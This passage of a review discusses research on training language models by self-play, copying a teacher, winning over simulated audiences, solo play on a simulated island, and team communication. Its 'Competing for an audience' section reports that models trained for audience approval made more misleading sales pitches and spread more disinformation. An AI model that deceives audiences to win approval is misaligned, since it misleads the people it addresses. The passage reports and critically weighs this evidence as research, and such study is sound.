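Other research raises the possibility that the results of the games hardly mattered. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Qwen2.5-Math models improved at mathematics even when their rewards had nothing to do with good reasoning. Some of these rewards were random, some depended only on the format of the answer, and some favoured wrong answers, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026).

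*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that random rewards raised one model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. But random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo2 families, or made them worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition.

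Researchers disagree about the cause:

- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with both families, and random rewards again helped the Qwen model but not the Llama one.
- The training method may favour existing habits. Random rewards should cancel out on average, but many methods limit how far one update can change the model. This limit may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help Qwen.
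- The strength of the model may matter more than its family. Some researchers calculate that the bias from limiting updates is too small to teach anything, and they find gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes random-reward training as mainly changing how confident a model is in its choice of words.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further and trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random word fragments. The results differed sharply depending on whether the nonsense came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its explanation is that the instruction can lead the model to work in a useful way, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to draw on what the model could already do.

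Self-play in *SPIRAL* differs from training with random rewards because winning depends at least partly on playing well. All five models improved, and Qwen3-4B-Base went from 6.2 to 13.3 on the AIME 2025 problems, where gains from random rewards had mostly disappeared. The AIME result is less decisive because the competition took place before Qwen3's release, so the model's training text could have included the problems.

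Liu and colleagues reply to the objection by noting that training against a random opponent, which they compare to a source of random rewards, did not help. But a model that plays better still wins more often against a random opponent, so its reward isn't random. Researchers could test the objection directly by keeping the self-play games but deciding each winner by coin toss. If benchmark scores rose almost as much, the model would have learned very little from competition.

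### Copying compared with competing

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much competition adds. The researchers started from the three *SPIRAL* games and had a language model write 26 more. To catch mistakes, a different model wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions produced different results.

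In the first stage of training, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to copy its reasoning and moves. This raised the smaller model's average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. In the second stage, the smaller model played against itself and reached 64.9. The larger model did not learn during its games, so the first stage contained no arms race, yet that stage produced 17.0 points of the 19.4-point gain.

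Li and colleagues also had the same teacher produce other material for copying, in similar amounts:

| Material copied from the teacher | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Game moves without the reasoning | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| The three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Problems that were not games | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| The larger set of games | 62.5 | 47.9 |

Copying moves alone made the models far worse, so the benefit came from the teacher's written reasoning. Whether that reasoning was about games or ordinary problems made little difference for the Qwen model, but ordinary problems were clearly better for the Mistral model. Games have the practical advantage that a program can work out the winner without being given an answer, whereas the researchers filtered solutions to the ordinary problems by checking them against answers supplied with the datasets.

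The self-play stage depended heavily on the baseline. A running average for each game and role works when there are three games, but this set had hundreds of variants, and each came up only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore combined two estimates:

b = (Kȳ + 4m) / (K + 4)

Here ȳ is the average result from K other plays of the same game and role in the current batch, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the role. If K is 4, ȳ is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the position was at each move. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 2.4 points with this baseline, but by only 0.2 with the older one. The other three models gained 0.3 to 2.8 points with the new baseline, while two of them got slightly worse with the old one. Each model played against copies of itself with both baselines, so these differences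 came from how training assigned credit for the results.

Self-play may have looked so much more powerful in *SPIRAL* because it came first in training. It added 10.5 points there, but 1.9 when Li and colleagues used the original three games and the original baseline after a stage of copying. The benchmarks differed, but the pattern suggests that copying and self-play largely bring out the same abilities, and that whichever comes first produces most of the measured gain. Self-play improved Qwen3-4B-Base most in logical reasoning (6.5 points), where the problems most resemble decisions in the games.

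### Competing for an audience

Competition might change how a model treats people as well as how well it reasons. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, a model read a product description and wrote two pitches. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. One training method made the model more likely to write the pitch most customers preferred. A second method also taught it to predict what the customers thought. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

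El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they come from different training methods:

| Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.28% |
| Preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Preferred pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.60% |

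The "increase in sales" is therefore a win rate 6.3 points above an even split, and the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. That difference is also hard to tell from chance. El and Zou had another model check the pitches for false claims three times, and it flagged 1.76% to 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.54% to 2.73% of the trained model's.

Some of the other results are stronger. When Qwen3-8B learned from both choices and thoughts, the share of its social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, with little variation between checks. One such post reported 80 deaths from a bombing, when the news article had said at least 78. But under the same training, the share of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

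El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist election rhetoric again increased on average. Election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness was more consistent and held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

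Training for an audience's approval can thus make a model less honest, though not always. This result is weaker evidence about arms races, because the audience never adapted. In one pitch, the trained model described a smartwatch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention, but no simulated customer received the case and learned to distrust the next pitch. Each model also learned from the audience's choices between its own drafts, not by competing with a rival that was also learning. The untrained models already made some false claims, perhaps because they had read so much advertising, so training changed how often they made them. To show that a model had acquired a motive to deceive, researchers would have to test whether it still misled customers when honest pitches sold better.

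### Alone on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed the rivals. They gave a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there alone, without a task or a reward. Every hour the researchers reset the island and started a fresh session, but each agent kept its notes.

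The agents climbed, built towers, bowled with the rock and laid out cubes as clock faces and constellations. One hopped around a ring of eight cubes under its own rule against touching the ground. Another reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, found the catches too quick to count, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play: invented rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agents seemed to pursue for their own sake. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

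The instructions may have encouraged this. A file describing the agent's character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also told the agent that it loved exploring and learning new things, and encouraged humour and strong opinions. The main prompt called the agent "a being living in your world". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

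The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the character file and with a prompt that gave little more than the location of the agent's files and controls. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description of a curious character was probably not the main cause. But five runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference, and these agents still had some encouragement from the automatic message and from their note templates, which included instructions to record useful techniques and to list what would confirm or refute each hypothesis.

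The choice of model seems to have mattered more. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full character file but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. Each model ran in its own company's coding software, which may account for part of the difference. The rest must come from how the developers trained the models beforehand.

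Much of what the agents did plainly came from human culture, since nothing on the island could have taught them about Orion or bowling. But they also learned things specific to the island. When the researchers asked them to get objects onto the highest point, experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects there in an hour, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. The model's network had not changed, so the difference came from their notes. When the researchers erased one agent's notes on making extra cubes by throwing the rock hard, the number of towers it could build in an hour fell from six to two.

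Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The researchers had not known this was possible, because a coding model had added the rule while writing the simulation. The seekers in hide-and-seek took hundreds of millions of games to find box surfing, and they found it only after their rivals had shut them out. Agents that already know about jumping and throwing evidently don't need a rival to find something their designers overlooked.

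Other agents might still have helped. One agent wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing, relied on that note for the rest of its 30 hours and never got onto a platform. Most of the others had learned how to climb onto platforms, and Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their discoveries. Other agents would then be valuable as sources of knowledge, as experts were for the agents that learned by following them.

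### What researchers expect from training among other agents

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, once drew much the same parallel as Leibo and colleagues. The forum post *An observation on self-play* discusses a slide on which he linked self-play to the biological theory that social life drives intelligence and joked that at least one scientific paper supported it.

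He was more reserved by November 2025. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said self-play had appealed to him as a way to improve models with computing power instead of more data. But he thought the older kind, in which agents simply compete, was too narrow and mainly developed skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He saw more promise in related methods, such as debate between models or rewarding one model for finding mistakes in another's work. The mathematics gains in *SPIRAL* count somewhat against his view that self-play is narrow, but *GAMESMITH*'s gains from self-play were concentrated in game-like problems, which supports it.

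Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a different limit in *SPADE*, which shares several authors with *SPIRAL*. A model that sets its own challenges cannot pose problems beyond its knowledge and may reinforce its own errors. In their system, one model both writes training environments and learns to solve them. They found it critical to base the environments on documents from a large text collection. Much of the novelty therefore still comes from outside the model.

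Companies publish few details about how much they train their leading models among other agents. The *SPADE* paper cites reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, but these environments need not contain other learners.

Leading models now work in large groups. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which tens of thousands of agents worked on a theorem related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. But agents can work in a group without learning in one. In many such systems, the designers decide in advance which agent does what and how the agents exchange results.

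The *s3* researchers instead trained teams of four identical small models to organise themselves. In one task, each agent held a secret number, and the team had to produce the full list in order. This gets harder as teams grow. If an agent successfully obtains each teammate's number 90% of the time, it collects all of them in 73% of attempts in a team of four, but in only 21% in a team of 16. Every agent received the same reward, which was higher if the team succeeded while writing less:

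R = 1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's text allowance used)

A team that failed got 0. No agent had a set role, and each chose when to send or read messages.

Teams of eight trained this way solved more than 25 times as many of these problems as the best alternative method. In a second task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit. Communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams' success rate was up to 9.4 points higher than that of the same number of agents that had trained and searched alone. This comparison is better than most because the lone agents had the same amount of training and could write as much text. However, it shows only that the team became more capable, and doesn't establish whether each member did.

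Training the agents together was not enough to produce this cooperation. When each agent earned reward only for its own success, a social dilemma undermined the team, because a message uses up part of the sender's allowance and most of its benefit goes to other agents. Selection for individual success had similarly made agents selfish in Cleanup.
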